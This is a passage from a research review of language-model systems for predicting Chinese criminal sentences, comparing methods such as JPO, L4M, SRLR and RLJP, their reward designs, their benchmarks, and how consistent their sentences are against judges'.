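With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, GLARE raised accuracy on charges from 82.5% to 89.7% in 1,000 cases sampled evenly across charges. Removing the past cases lowered accuracy to 80.0%, below the model's score with no aids. Removing only live search lowered it to 89.6%, a difference of one case, and lowered accuracy on articles of law by 0.9 points.

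The written explanations helped mainly with difficult charges. Across all cases, the same model scored 89.4% when given past cases with only the facts and the outcome. On rare or easily confused charges, it scored 84.6% with those past cases and 90.7% with GLARE.

Yang and colleagues left out prison terms because they considered sentencing too subjective for current models. *LegalEvolver*, by a team that includes all three of them, later tested GLARE on prison terms. With Qwen3-8B on CAIL2018 cases, accuracy was 8.7% when the model answered directly, 10.2% with an ordinary search agent and 10.3% with GLARE. Fine-tuning on successful search runs raised it to 20.0%, and the team's full system reached 22.1%. These scores are much lower than MSR²'s, probably in part because the test gives rare charges as much weight as common ones, but the pattern is the same. Searching hardly improved the prison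 terms until the researchers trained the model, and even then the full system scored only two points higher than TopJudge, a classifier from 2018, which reached 20.1%.

#### VERDICT

*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five agents modelled on court staff. One extracts the facts, one finds statutes, one drafts an opinion, one checks the draft and can send it back, and one gives the final judgment. The checking agent and the final agent can also consult a memory of past cases and short rules that a language model distilled from them. One such rule is that an assault in a public place to vent anger counts as "picking quarrels", not intentional injury.

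On 8,199 cases decided after 1 January 2025, VERDICT put 45.68% of prison terms in the right band, compared with 35.38% for DeepSeek-V3 with retrieved statutes. But PLJP scored 44.25%, and EPM, a classifier from 2022, scored 43.44%, so VERDICT's five agents gained little over much simpler systems. Removing the memory lowered accuracy by about a point, to 44.71%, but macro-F1 fell from 29.32 to 24.10. The memory seems to help mostly with the less common bands.

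The printed prompts suggest why checking drafts didn't help more. The drafting agent proposes only an article, and the checking agent reviews only that choice. The final agent then sets the prison term, and no other agent reviews it, so the loop can't catch a term that is too long for the facts.

### Test cases among the stored judgments

A collection of more than ten million judgments might include the cases used in the test. If it does, a search could return the sentence the court imposed, and the system would score well by copying it.

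PLJP avoids this by drawing its 4,000 stored cases from the training set. VERDICT's date limit instead keeps the test cases out of the language models' original training data. Chen and colleagues describe the size and search method of their judgment index but mention no filter for test cases. Even a filter for exact matches could miss an appeal ruling on the same crime or a separate judgment against an accomplice.

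The scores suggest that copying was rare, if it happened at all. If searches often returned the original judgment, the untrained model should have gained far more than one point from the extra sources, and the trained one should have got more than 44% right. The model also gets only three results per search, and a short query about fraud and forgiveness is unlikely to find one particular case among ten million. But a trained model that put distinctive facts into its queries would find the original judgment more often, and training would reward this. Chen and colleagues could test for copying by removing the original judgments and running MSR² again.

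### What 44% means

MSR² chose the right band in about 752 of 1,698 cases, or 44%. The word-frequency classifier got 33%, which is a more realistic baseline than the 10% expected from guessing evenly among ten bands. MSR² found only 31% of the cases in each band on average, so it did worse on the less common bands.

One band spans three months and another three years, so a prediction in the right band can also be further from the court's sentence than one in the wrong band. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target either, because two judges might give different terms on identical facts. The researchers didn't measure how often that happens, so it's unclear how much of the 56% error rate is the system's fault.

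A drafting aid with this accuracy would still propose a term in the wrong band more than half the time. Its search record could be more useful to a judge than the term it proposes, since a judge can check in a minute whether the Hunan rules treat RMB 50,000 as "huge". Finding such thresholds should mainly help keep sentences within the legal range, but Chen and colleagues report only agreement with the courts' bands, not how many of the proposed terms were lawful.

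## Is it better to train the reasoning steps than to prompt them?

For a small model, training works far better than prompting. MSR² gained more from training than from its prompts and searches combined. Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), which trains a model to write four fixed steps, raised one model's sentencing score from 0.211 to 0.551, but most of that gain probably doesn't come from the four steps. Strong models score nearly as well with prompting alone.

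### Learning the rationales

JPO has two stages. In the first, a teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, receives the facts of a case together with the court's judgment and writes a rationale in four steps:

1. **Facts.** Extract the key facts.
2. **Statute.** Find the relevant provisions and match their elements to the facts.
3. **Charge.** Determine the charge from the first two steps.
4. **Sentence.** State the sentencing range, set a starting point within it, adjust for the circumstances and give a term.

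The last step includes the starting point and adjustments that the syllogism and ADAPT templates leave out. A smaller model then learns to write both the rationale and the answer from the facts alone. *JPO* used 239,515 cases from judgments from 2024 to 2026 for this stage and kept 20,396 others for testing.

Like the model that wrote ADAPT's training chains, the teacher has the answer and can write reasons to fit it. The team saw this in early experiments, so they instructed the teacher to work forward from the facts. When it started from the answer instead, the final sentence score was 0.522 rather than 0.551, and the trained model responded less reliably to edited facts.

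The teacher's ability makes little difference, as long as the teacher has the court's answer. The final score was 0.532 with rationales from Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as the student, and 0.558 with rationales from Claude Opus 4.8.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. Each draft earns a reward:

*R* = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

Accuracy covers the articles, the charge, the term and the answer format. Completeness depends on whether all four steps are present and long enough. Consistency is the average of three scores for how well the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles, and the term fits the charge.

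### The sentence score

The sentence score is exp(−3 × |*p* − *t*| ÷ *t*), where *t* is the true term and *p* is the predicted term. If the court gave 12 months and the model predicts 15, the relative error is 0.25 and the score is exp(−0.75), or 0.47. The same three-month error scores 0.86 on a five-year sentence but 0.17 on a five-month one. The median sentence in the dataset is seven months, so an error of a few months often lowers the score sharply.

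The score also penalises overestimates more than underestimates. For a 12-month sentence, predicting 24 months scores 0.05 and predicting six scores 0.22. A model that can't distinguish cases that deserve six months from those that deserve 24 scores higher on average by predicting six.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | 2024–2026 cases | CAIL2018 | LawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
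| Untrained | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.182 |
| After learning the rationales | 0.422 | 0.399 | 0.377 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.493 |

The model didn't train on CAIL2018 or LawBench, so the gains carry over to older cases. But with a score of 0.551, its predictions still aren't very accurate. If every prediction were off by 20%, the score would be 0.549. Because of the scoring curve's shape, errors that vary in size score higher than equal errors with the same average, so the real average error must be at least about 20%.

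The accuracy part of the reward uses the same formula as the test, which could inflate JPO's score. The team rescored the drafts with multipliers from 1 to 5 instead of 3, and JPO kept its lead each time. However, all of these versions measure relative error, and none shows whether a term is lawful.

The first stage doubled the score, but during it the model both practised the four steps and saw nearly a quarter of a million real court sentences. No version in the table was trained on the courts' answers without the written steps, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. In the MSR² experiments, fine-tuning alone more than doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which suggests that exposure to real sentences accounts for much of the gain.

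*LegalEvolver* offers some evidence that trained models learn more than the most common prison terms. On its CAIL2018 test, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted prison terms about as accurately as LawFormer, a legal text classifier. Its macro-F1 was 20.5 against LawFormer's 12.5, so it did better on the less common terms. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct outcomes then added only 1.2 points of accuracy.

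### Free-form reasoning under the same training

The JPO team tested the four steps by training Qwen2.5-7B with other reasoning formats, adapting the rewards to each. The four steps scored 0.551 on sentencing, compared with 0.525 for a tree of legal issues, 0.517 for a three-step format that puts sentencing inside the charge step, and 0.503 for free-form reasoning.

Training with free-form reasoning therefore accounted for 0.292 of the total gain of 0.340, or about 86%, and the four steps added the rest. This smaller gain may not come entirely from better reasoning, because the four-step format also has a separate sentencing step to which the team could attach a consistency reward.

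This result points in the same direction as the earlier ADAPT results, where training on legal steps also gave better prison terms than training on general reasoning. A fixed format seems to help a small model somewhat, as long as the format includes a step for the sentence.

### Strong models with only a prompt

The team also tested larger models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.512 on the 2024–2026 cases and GPT-5.2 scored 0.489. Neither was trained on this dataset, while JPO's models had learned from hundreds of thousands of similar cases, so the comparison can't show that a small trained model reasons better about law.

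A capable model can do well without the training. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.04 of the trained 7B model and scored more than twice as high as the untrained one. It also wrote all four steps in 96% of its answers, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Small models need training partly because they don't follow the format reliably, whereas strong models already do.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely changed the scores, which were 0.510 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.485 for GPT-5.2. Examples can show a model the format, but three cases provide little information about the sentences courts usually impose for each of the dataset's 192 charges. A list of typical sentences or the local guidelines might help more, though the team didn't test either.

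The best models of late 2026 are stronger than both of these and might match or beat the trained 7B model from a prompt alone. The remaining argument for training is cost. The team estimates that processing 1,000 cases costs about $0.16 with a trained 3B model, $1.90 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $9.70 with GPT-5.2. A small model can also run on a court's own computers, which may matter more than the savings.

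### What the experts accepted

A better score doesn't necessarily mean better reasons, so three legal experts rated drafts for 800 test cases. For each case they saw drafts from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B in random order, without knowing which version wrote which, and marked every step as satisfactory or not. The table gives the average share of steps they accepted:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | Statute | Charge | Sentence |
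|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62% | 51% | 49% | 28% |
| After learning the rationales | 71% | 66% | 59% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88% | 81% | 77% | 70% |

The experts agreed with each other fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They could probably recognise many of the untrained model's drafts, because these often lacked a step. This is less of a problem for the two trained versions, which wrote all four steps in 92% and 97% of cases. The 23-point improvement on the sentencing step is therefore the best evidence that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning as well as the numbers. The experts still rejected 30% of the final model's sentencing steps.

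JPO also does much worse outside the simple cases it trained on. The team tested the same models, without retraining, on 1,000 cases with several charges and 800 with several defendants:

| Type of case | After learning the rationales | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One defendant, usually one charge | 0.422 | 0.551 |
| Several charges | 0.348 | 0.452 |
| Several defendants | 0.246 | 0.351 |

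Reinforcement learning also helped on harder cases, raising scores by just over 0.1 in both groups. But the fully trained model scored lower on cases with several defendants than the model without reinforcement learning scored on ordinary cases. The four steps cover one person, from the facts to the sentence, and JPO has no step for deciding who did what. The team suggests giving each defendant a separate chain of reasoning.

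### Rewarding agreement between steps

The consistency reward is the most distinctive part of JPO, and removing it hurt sentencing more than removing any other part. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B's sentence score fell from 0.536 to 0.481, while its F1 score on charges fell only from 0.921 to 0.908. Removing the completeness reward lowered the sentence score to 0.512.

Measured consistency also fell, from 0.791 to 0.682, but this is weak evidence because the metric averages the same three scores that the reward uses, and a model trained on those scores should do well on them. *JPO* acknowledges the overlap and treats the results on articles, charges and terms as its main evidence.

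#### How the three scores work

The first score uses a simple statistical classifier to estimate how likely each cited article is, based on the words in the facts. The second uses a table that gives each pair of article and charge 2 points if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the link is indirect, and 0 otherwise. The third compares the predicted term with past sentences for the same charge.

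For the third score, the team fits a bell curve to each charge's sentences, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A predicted term *p* within the observed range then scores exp(−(*p* − μ)² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 at the mean and falls towards zero on both sides.

The consistency score measures how typical a predicted prison term is for the charge. Suppose sentences for a charge average 14 months with a standard deviation of 8, and the court gives 30 months for an unusually serious case. A correct prediction of 30 months scores only 0.14, while a prediction of 14 months scores the maximum of 1.

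The accuracy reward only partly counteracts this. Predictions of 24 and 36 months are equally far from the court's 30, so both have a sentence score of 0.55, but their consistency scores are 0.46 and 0.02 respectively. Training would therefore favour 24 months, which is closer to the average. Training can thus raise measured consistency by moving the predicted sentences in unusual cases towards the average.

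JPO also uses the same score to adjust the size of each word's update, which depends partly on the consistency of the step the word belongs to. When the sentencing step gives a more typical prison term, its words are reinforced more in a good draft and penalized less in a bad one.

#### What typicality leaves out

Charges are too broad for this purpose. Every fraud sentence is scored on the same bell curve, whether the defendant took a "large" or an "especially huge" amount. In Deng's case, two years would be below the legal minimum, but the score wouldn't reflect that because its range covers all the fraud sentences in the training data. Chen and colleagues' reward for sentencing factors at least depends on the facts of the case.

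The JPO team acknowledge this limit. They call the score "a statistical plausibility signal rather than a normative sentencing model", and say that a charge alone can't fully represent aggravating and mitigating circumstances. The score's rank correlation with the experts' ratings of the sentencing step was 0.64, the lowest of the three but still substantial. However, typical sentences are right for typical cases, so a good correlation across 800 cases doesn't show that the score works for unusual ones.

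The ablation has the same problem. Removing only the charge-to-sentence reward lowered the 3B model's sentence score to 0.497, a bigger drop than removing either of the other two rewards caused. The reward may have made the reasoning more coherent, or it may just have taught the model the usual term for each charge. Either would raise the average score. It would help to compare how much the predicted terms and the courts' terms vary within each charge, with and without the reward.

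#### Reading the steps

The three scores are based on the facts of the case and the articles, charge and term in the draft's answer, not on the written argument. If the argument supported a three-year sentence but the answer gave eight months, the contradiction would not lower any of the scores.

One of the paper's worked cases shows what this can miss. A man pushed his neighbour during a dispute about drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke his leg. The draft set a starting point of about one year, then reduced it to 10 months because the man had surrendered and confessed. Neither appears in the facts printed with the case. The court gave 12 months, so the starting point was about right and the apparently invented surrender made the prediction worse.

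Other researchers have built rewards that do depend on what the reasoning says. *CORA* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, trains a small model to judge whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. A reward like this could catch the contradiction between three years and eight months, but not the surrender, since a surrender would support a lower sentence.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) instead checks each sentence of the reasoning against the source material and scores it 1 if it is faithful and −1 if not. That could catch the surrender. But because every faithful sentence was rewarded, the models began writing correct sentences that added nothing, and the researchers had to penalize these. In a criminal draft, such padding might be a long restatement of the facts before an unexplained punishment.

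Rewarding form is even riskier when nothing rewards a correct answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model hit its 256-token limit before giving an answer. JPO is much less exposed to this problem because accuracy makes up three quarters of its reward and the reward for length is capped.

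### LegalΔ and Unilaw-R1

Two systems from 2025 also train legal reasoning but use different signals. *LegalΔ* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards reasoning that makes the model more confident in its answer. The model first learns from 450 rationales written by DeepSeek-R1. During reinforcement learning, the system compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the reasoning. It then multiplies the reward for correctness by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the reasoning increases that confidence.

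This discourages reasoning that has no effect on the answer. However, writing "the term should be eight months" in the chain would also make the model more confident in eight months, even without a legal argument for that term.

The correctness reward for prison terms is also very lenient. It is exp(−|log *p* − log *t*| ÷ *c*), with *c* set to 36. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 120 months for a 12-month sentence earns 0.94 out of 1. Training compares drafts with one another, so small differences in this reward can still count, but changes in confidence could easily outweigh them. The value of 36 may be a misprint.

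Dai and colleagues tested prison terms on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, with these accuracies for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Version | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.3% | 42.6% |
| Learning the rationales only | 50.2% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Both stages, without the confidence signal | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Full LegalΔ | 64.8% | 67.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Skipping the rationales gave the best result for the 7B model but lowered the 14B model's score by almost ten points. In JPO the rationales were essential, since reinforcement learning without them took the 3B model only to 0.295, while training on the rationales alone took it to 0.391. The amount of data may explain some of this, because a model can learn a format from 450 examples but not the usual sentences for hundreds of offences.

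The two papers use different metrics, so their scores aren't comparable. But *JPO* also reports results for Qwen2.5-3B retrained with LegalΔ's method on JPO's data. That model scored 0.479 on sentencing, compared with 0.454 for reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes and 0.536 for JPO. This favours JPO, although researchers usually put more work into tuning their own method than a competitor's.

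Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained *Unilaw-R1*, a 7B model, on about 17,000 multiple-choice questions with rationales from DeepSeek-R1. Their reward is 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity. Qwen2.5-7B grades validity from 0 to 2, checking points such as the citations and whether the reasoning applies a rule to the facts. Unlike JPO's scores, this grade takes the argument itself into account. But Unilaw-R1 also started from Qwen2.5-7B, so the grader may share its misunderstandings of the law.

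On LawBench, the model's average score was 52.3 before training, 52.2 after learning the rationales and 54.2 after reinforcement learning. Only two of the benchmark's 20 tasks concern prison terms, and Cai and colleagues don't report those results separately, so the average could have risen two points without any improvement in sentencing.

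## Can rules do the sentencing calculation?

JPO trains a model to imitate the steps of a sentencing calculation. Chinese courts have official instructions for that calculation, so another option is to write the instructions as a program and use the language model only to extract the facts. This works well for choosing the sentencing range, at least for one offence that suits it. It works less well for calculating the exact term, because the instructions leave much of it to the judge and models often miss facts the program needs.

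### The official steps

The Supreme People's Court introduced numerical guidelines partly because the statutory ranges are so wide. Before the reform, about 40% of the ranges for fixed prison terms spanned more than five years. The first national guidelines, from 2013, covered 15 common offences, and the Court added eight more in 2017. Luo (2021), reporting for the news agency Xinhua, describes the version that took effect on 1 July 2021. The Court issued it jointly with the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecution body, and it covers prison terms for 23 offences. The calculation has four steps:

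1. **Starting point.** The judge uses the basic facts of the offence to choose the sentencing range and a starting point within it.
2. **Benchmark term.** The judge adds time for other facts about the offence, such as a larger amount or greater harm. For drug trafficking, these include the number of deals, the number of people involved and the quantity.
3. **Adjustment.** The judge raises or lowers the benchmark by a percentage for each sentencing factor.
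4. **Final term.** The judge checks the result against the statutory range and the case as a whole, then sets the sentence.

Provinces set many of the numbers. For example, Henan's 2014 rules on intentional injury added three to six months for each further victim with minor injuries and one to two years for each further victim with serious injuries.

Some of the instructions don't include a number. According to Caixin's *China Toughens Sentencing Guidelines for Child Sex Abusers* (2021), the guidelines urge courts to deal strictly with child sexual abuse and phone scams. A program could follow that instruction only after someone had decided what "strictly" means in months.

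### Deng's three years

In Deng's case, the statutory minimum overrides most of the calculation. The guideline that MSR² found allows a reduction of up to 40% for compensation with forgiveness, and the 2013 national guidelines allowed up to 20% for a confession. With those figures and an assumed starting point, the steps look like this:

1. **Range:** RMB 50,000 is a "huge" amount in Hunan, so the range is 36 to 120 months.
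2. **Starting point:** Assume 42 months.
3. **Benchmark:** Assume the judge adds nothing, since there was one victim and one payment. The benchmark is also 42 months.
4. **Adjustment:** Adding the two maximum reductions gives 60%, and 42 × (1 − 0.6) = 16.8 months. Applying one after the other gives 42 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 20.2 months.
5. **Final term:** Both results are below the minimum, so the sentence is 36 months.

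The court can't normally go lower because Chinese law distinguishes a lighter punishment, which stays within the range, from a mitigated one, which goes below it. IBJ's *A Training Manual for the Duty Lawyers’ Scheme in China* (2022) reprints the Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation of the Criminal Procedure Law, which applies this distinction to defendants who admit guilt and accept punishment. Under Article 355, courts should generally give them a lighter sentence, but may go below the range only if the case has a statutory mitigating factor. An ordinary confession and the victim's forgiveness don't qualify.

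Deng's sentence therefore falls by only six months, rather than the 25 that the full reduction would have taken off. The minimum also makes his sentence easy to calculate, since any total reduction of more than about 14% gives 36 months.

The rules leave much more discretion higher in the range. The percentages are maximums, so with the same two factors, a benchmark of 100 months could become anything from 40 to 100 months. The guidelines alone don't determine which figure a program should choose.

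### A rule graph for traffic accidents

SRLR, which Shen and colleagues built by turning traffic accident law into executable rules, avoids this problem by giving only a sentencing range. They argue that asking a model for an exact number of months doesn't match how Chinese judges decide, since judges start with the range. But judges then settle on a number of months, so SRLR covers only the first part of their task.

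Legal experts reduced the law on this offence to 19 elements, each either present or absent. These include the number of deaths, whether the driver had been drinking, who was responsible and whether the driver fled. The experts then connected the elements with AND, OR and similar operators in a graph that leads to a sentence of under three years, three to seven years, or more than seven years.

The language model identifies which elements are present in the facts, and the program follows the graph to a sentencing range, so the model does not need to know the sentencing rules. If a driver is mainly responsible for a crash that kills one person, the graph leads to the lowest range. If the driver also fled, the range is three to seven years. If the victim died because the driver fled, it is more than seven years.

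Shen and colleagues tested ten models on 3,000 judgments from after 2021. The table shows how often five of them got the range right:

| Model | Plain question | Law as text | SRLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.20% | 81.40% | 92.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.03% | 92.13% | 92.17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.00% | 84.47% | 92.10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.60% | 58.67% | 89.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.37% | 38.20% | 80.03% |

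A program that always answered "under three years" would score 82.3%, because 2,468 of the 3,000 sentences are in that range. Only three of the ten models beat that score with a plain question, and GPT-4o didn't reach it even with the law in its prompt. With SRLR, nine of the ten beat it, scoring between 89.2% and 92.2%. So the rules make the choice of model matter much less. DeepSeek-R1, however, gains almost nothing from them over reading the law as text.

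Shen and colleagues didn't test SRLR without its graph. The closest comparison gives the model the law as text, but it also changes the task from reporting 19 specific elements to answering one broad question. Testing a model that extracts the elements and then chooses the range itself would show how much the graph contributes.

The best models all score about 92%, which suggests that some errors don't come from the models. One possible cause is the labels, which experts took from the court's final sentence. A driver who fled but later surrendered might belong in the three-to-seven-year range and still get two years, because surrender is a statutory ground for mitigation. Surrender isn't among the 19 elements, so SRLR could identify the right range for the offence and still be marked wrong.

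### A solver with two advocates

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, built a system for criminal law more broadly, called L4M. It uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. L4M works as follows:

1. A language model converts each article into rules in advance. Like the triplets in LegalChainReasoner, they link conditions to punishments, but in code that the solver can run.
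2. Two models read the same case, one with instructions to maximise the chance of conviction and the other to maximise the chance of acquittal. Each lists the facts and the articles it considers relevant.
3. A neutral model translates both lists into code.
4. The solver keeps the articles whose conditions the facts meet. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the smallest set of conflicting statements, and the model that produced them revises only those. After three rounds, a person can step in.
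5. A judge model writes the verdict, the sentence and the reasons.

In the printed example, a man named Gong sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six drug tablets for RMB 1,000. The prosecution model picked out his earlier drug convictions, while the defence model emphasised the small quantity and his confession. The solver tested the branches of Article 347, on drug trafficking, starting with the harshest. It rejected those for large quantities, medium quantities and serious circumstances, which left the sentencing range of up to three years.

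The judge model then proposed two years, but the court had given 14 months. The rules printed with the example contain no starting point or percentages, so they can't explain why the answer was two years rather than one. Chen, Cai and colleagues also describe a step in which the solver finds the lowest penalty the guidelines allow, but the example doesn't include it.

#### Errors and legality

The researchers tested L4M on cases sampled from a set of 11,200. The table shows the mean absolute error in months, first when each system had to find the articles itself and then when it received the correct ones:

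| System | Finds the articles itself | Receives the correct articles | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.66 | 20.46 | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved statutes | 25.30 | 24.09 | 93.0% |
| o4-mini | 28.56 | 26.36 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.58 | 14.89 | 64.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.01 | 16.25 | 91.0% |
| L4M | 17.32 | 12.10 | 94.1% |

L4M uses GPT-4o to convert the statutes and o4-mini for everything else, so o4-mini alone is probably the fairest baseline. L4M's error was 11 months smaller than o4-mini's when both had to find the statutory articles and 14 months smaller when both were given them. But Claude 4 Sonnet, without a solver, did slightly better than L4M when both had to find the articles, which is the more realistic test.

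A sentence counts as valid if the solver finds no contradiction and the term is within the range of every article the system cited. Because the system chooses the articles, a sentence can pass even if those articles are the wrong ones. About 6% of L4M's sentences failed the check despite the solver. Passing is also weak evidence that a sentence is accurate, since o4-mini passed almost as often but missed the court's term by more than two years on average.

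Removing the defence model raised the error from 17.32 to 20.00 months, but the ablation doesn't show how much the solver helps. Chen, Cai and colleagues report an error of 25.30 months without the solver, but that figure and both scores for finding articles are identical to those of GPT-4o with retrieved statutes. The result seems to be that same baseline, relabelled. If so, it also lacks the two advocates and uses a different model from the full system, so comparing the two can't isolate the solver's effect.

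#### Changing the facts

Chen, Cai and colleagues also tested whether systems change the provisions they cite when the facts change. They created 3,622 altered cases by adding facts, such as a voluntary surrender, that should make additional provisions apply. Change accuracy is the share of those additional provisions that a system cites. L4M scored 56.25%, compared with 55.93% for DeepSeek-V3, 51.50% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 50.67% for GPT-4o and 46.33% for o4-mini.

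L4M therefore missed over 40% of the changes, although the inserted text described them directly. The researchers point out that the result still depends on how accurately the language model extracts the facts. If the model fails to extract a surrender, the solver cannot include it in the calculation.

The test is also lenient in some ways. It doesn't penalise irrelevant citations, so a system that cited every general provision would score 100%. It only adds facts, so it can't show whether a system stops citing a provision when the reason for it is removed. It also doesn't check whether the prison term changes.

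A program would need the general provisions in this test to work out the percentages for step three of the official calculation, because they cover factors such as surrender, recidivism and age. On ordinary cases, L4M's F1 score for these provisions was only 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the articles on specific crimes.

### Rules written by a model

SRLR and L4M take their rules from the law. *RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also uses past cases. For each outcome, such as an article combined with a band of prison terms, a language model reads the article and three cases that ended that way, then writes a rule in first-order logic, a notation for precise statements about people, things and their properties. An invented example, translated into English, is "if someone secretly took property, the amount was small and the person confessed, then Article 264 applies and the term is up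 to six months".

The first draft of a rule is often too loose, so the system improves it by testing it on similar cases with different outcomes:

1. A model uses the rule to answer multiple-choice questions about these cases, and the system records its accuracy.
2. Another prompt compares the right and wrong answers and suggests which parts of the rule to keep and which to change.
3. The model rewrites the rule, and the system tests the new version.
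4. The system always revises the best version so far, until one is accurate enough or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

For a new case, BERT proposes ten likely outcomes. Llama 3 then compares the facts with the rule for each one and chooses. These are the accuracies for prison terms:

| Version | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | 12.00% | 15.66% |
| BERT alone | 40.00% | 36.80% |
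| RLJP without rules | 28.05% | 20.12% |
| RLJP with unrefined rules | 39.74% | 37.35% |
| Full RLJP | 54.72% | 48.50% |

Removing the rules lowered accuracy by more than 26 points on each dataset, but that drop overstates the system's gain over BERT, which supplies its candidates. Without the rules, the system did worse than BERT alone, so Llama 3 was making BERT's suggestions worse. Unrefined rules only brought accuracy back to about BERT's level. With refined rules, the system beat BERT by 15 points on one dataset and 12 on the other.

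Refining the rules can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues revised the latest version of each rule instead of the best one, accuracy on CAIL2018 fell to 20.81%, far below that of the unrefined rules. They attribute the drop to rules that fit a few cases too closely. Even the full system's accuracy on the longest 5% of cases was only 35.14% on CAIL2018 and 31.70% on CJO22.

Llama 3 applies RLJP's rules by reasoning in ordinary text, without the certainty of a program, so it can misread or ignore a condition. The rules for prison terms also summarise what courts did in earlier cases, which may help predict a sentence but doesn't ensure that it is lawful.

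### What a program can guarantee

If a deterministic program sets the final term, the same extracted facts always give the same sentence. If the program also limits the term to the range that the rules assign to those facts, the sentence always complies with the law as encoded. Of these three systems, only SRLR has a program produce the result, which is a range. In L4M and RLJP, a language model produces the final answer, so neither guarantee holds.

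The guarantees don't cover the extraction. If a model identified each of SRLR's 19 elements correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 19 right in only 83% of cases. Many errors wouldn't change the range, but an error at a threshold would. If a model recorded Deng's deposit as RMB 5,000, a program would apply the wrong range without any sign of a problem. Liu and colleagues' penalty programs had this problem with fraud.

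A court could catch many such errors by having someone confirm the extracted facts before the program runs. Checking 19 short answers takes less time than checking the reasoning in a whole draft, and the program would do the rest the same way every time.

Vague legal terms are harder to handle because they blur the line between extracting facts and applying the law. L4M's rules for Article 347 give three to seven years for a small quantity of drugs with "serious circumstances". The solver can apply that rule only after a language model has decided whether the circumstances were serious, which may be the main legal question in the case. Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions. Traffic accident law is a good fit for SRLR partly because a model can count many of its conditions, such as deaths and injuries, or find them stated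 in the facts.

Coverage is another limit. SRLR's experts encoded one offence and the national guidelines cover 23, whereas CAIL2018 contains 202 charges. Even for the offences they covered, Henan's 2014 rules excluded life sentences, suspended sentences, and any robbery, rape or intentional injury that caused a death. A program would have no official numbers to use in such cases.

Someone also has to keep a separate version of the rules up to date for each province. Shen and colleagues suggest generating the graphs automatically from legal documents, and L4M already uses a language model to convert its statutes. Automation saves work, but a mistake in one rule would affect every case that depends on it, so people would still need to check the rules before use, as Shi and colleagues did with their triplets.

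## Do these methods make sentences more consistent?

A program that calculates the prison term gives the same sentence whenever it receives the same facts, but a language model may not, so researchers have to measure how much its sentences vary. In research from the University of Haifa, models' sentences varied less than judges' did. In a Polish study, one model's sentences for nearly identical thefts ranged from 0 to 40 months.

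There appears to be no published experiment that compares how much a model's criminal sentences vary with and without the law in its prompt. The best evidence that written reasoning steps help comes from a different kind of test, in which researchers changed a decisive fact and checked whether the model's answer changed too.

### Three models and 123 retired judges

Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models with no examples (zero-shot), with a few worked examples (few-shot), and with an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought). The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Each model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own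 sentences were.

Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges. They use the judges' average as a minimal standard because nobody knows the correct sentence. But a model can beat the judges by this standard even if its sentences are always harsher than their average. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 8 years differs from it by only 2 years, so it counts as more accurate than the judges.

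Let σ be the standard deviation of the judges' sentences, *b* the difference between the model's average sentence and theirs, and *s* the standard deviation of the model's sentences. The model's typical distance from the judges' average is √(*b*² + *s*²). If this is less than σ, the model is typically closer to that average than a judge is. The more the judges disagree, the larger the model's error can be while still meeting this condition.

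The comparison is also between the variation among 123 judges and the variation in the output of a few programs. A single judge who could hear the same case many times, without remembering it, would probably also vary less than 123 judges do. The difference still matters to defendants, because which judge they get is partly luck. If every judge followed the same model, luck would matter less, but every court would make the same mistakes.

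The main result covers all three models and isn't specific to any one prompt. It is good evidence that models can be more consistent than a group of judges, but not that step-by-step reasoning makes them more consistent.

A second study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (Gazal-Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, 2026), used real cases. It found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similarly severe. The models' sentences were also consistent across repeated runs of the same model and across different models.

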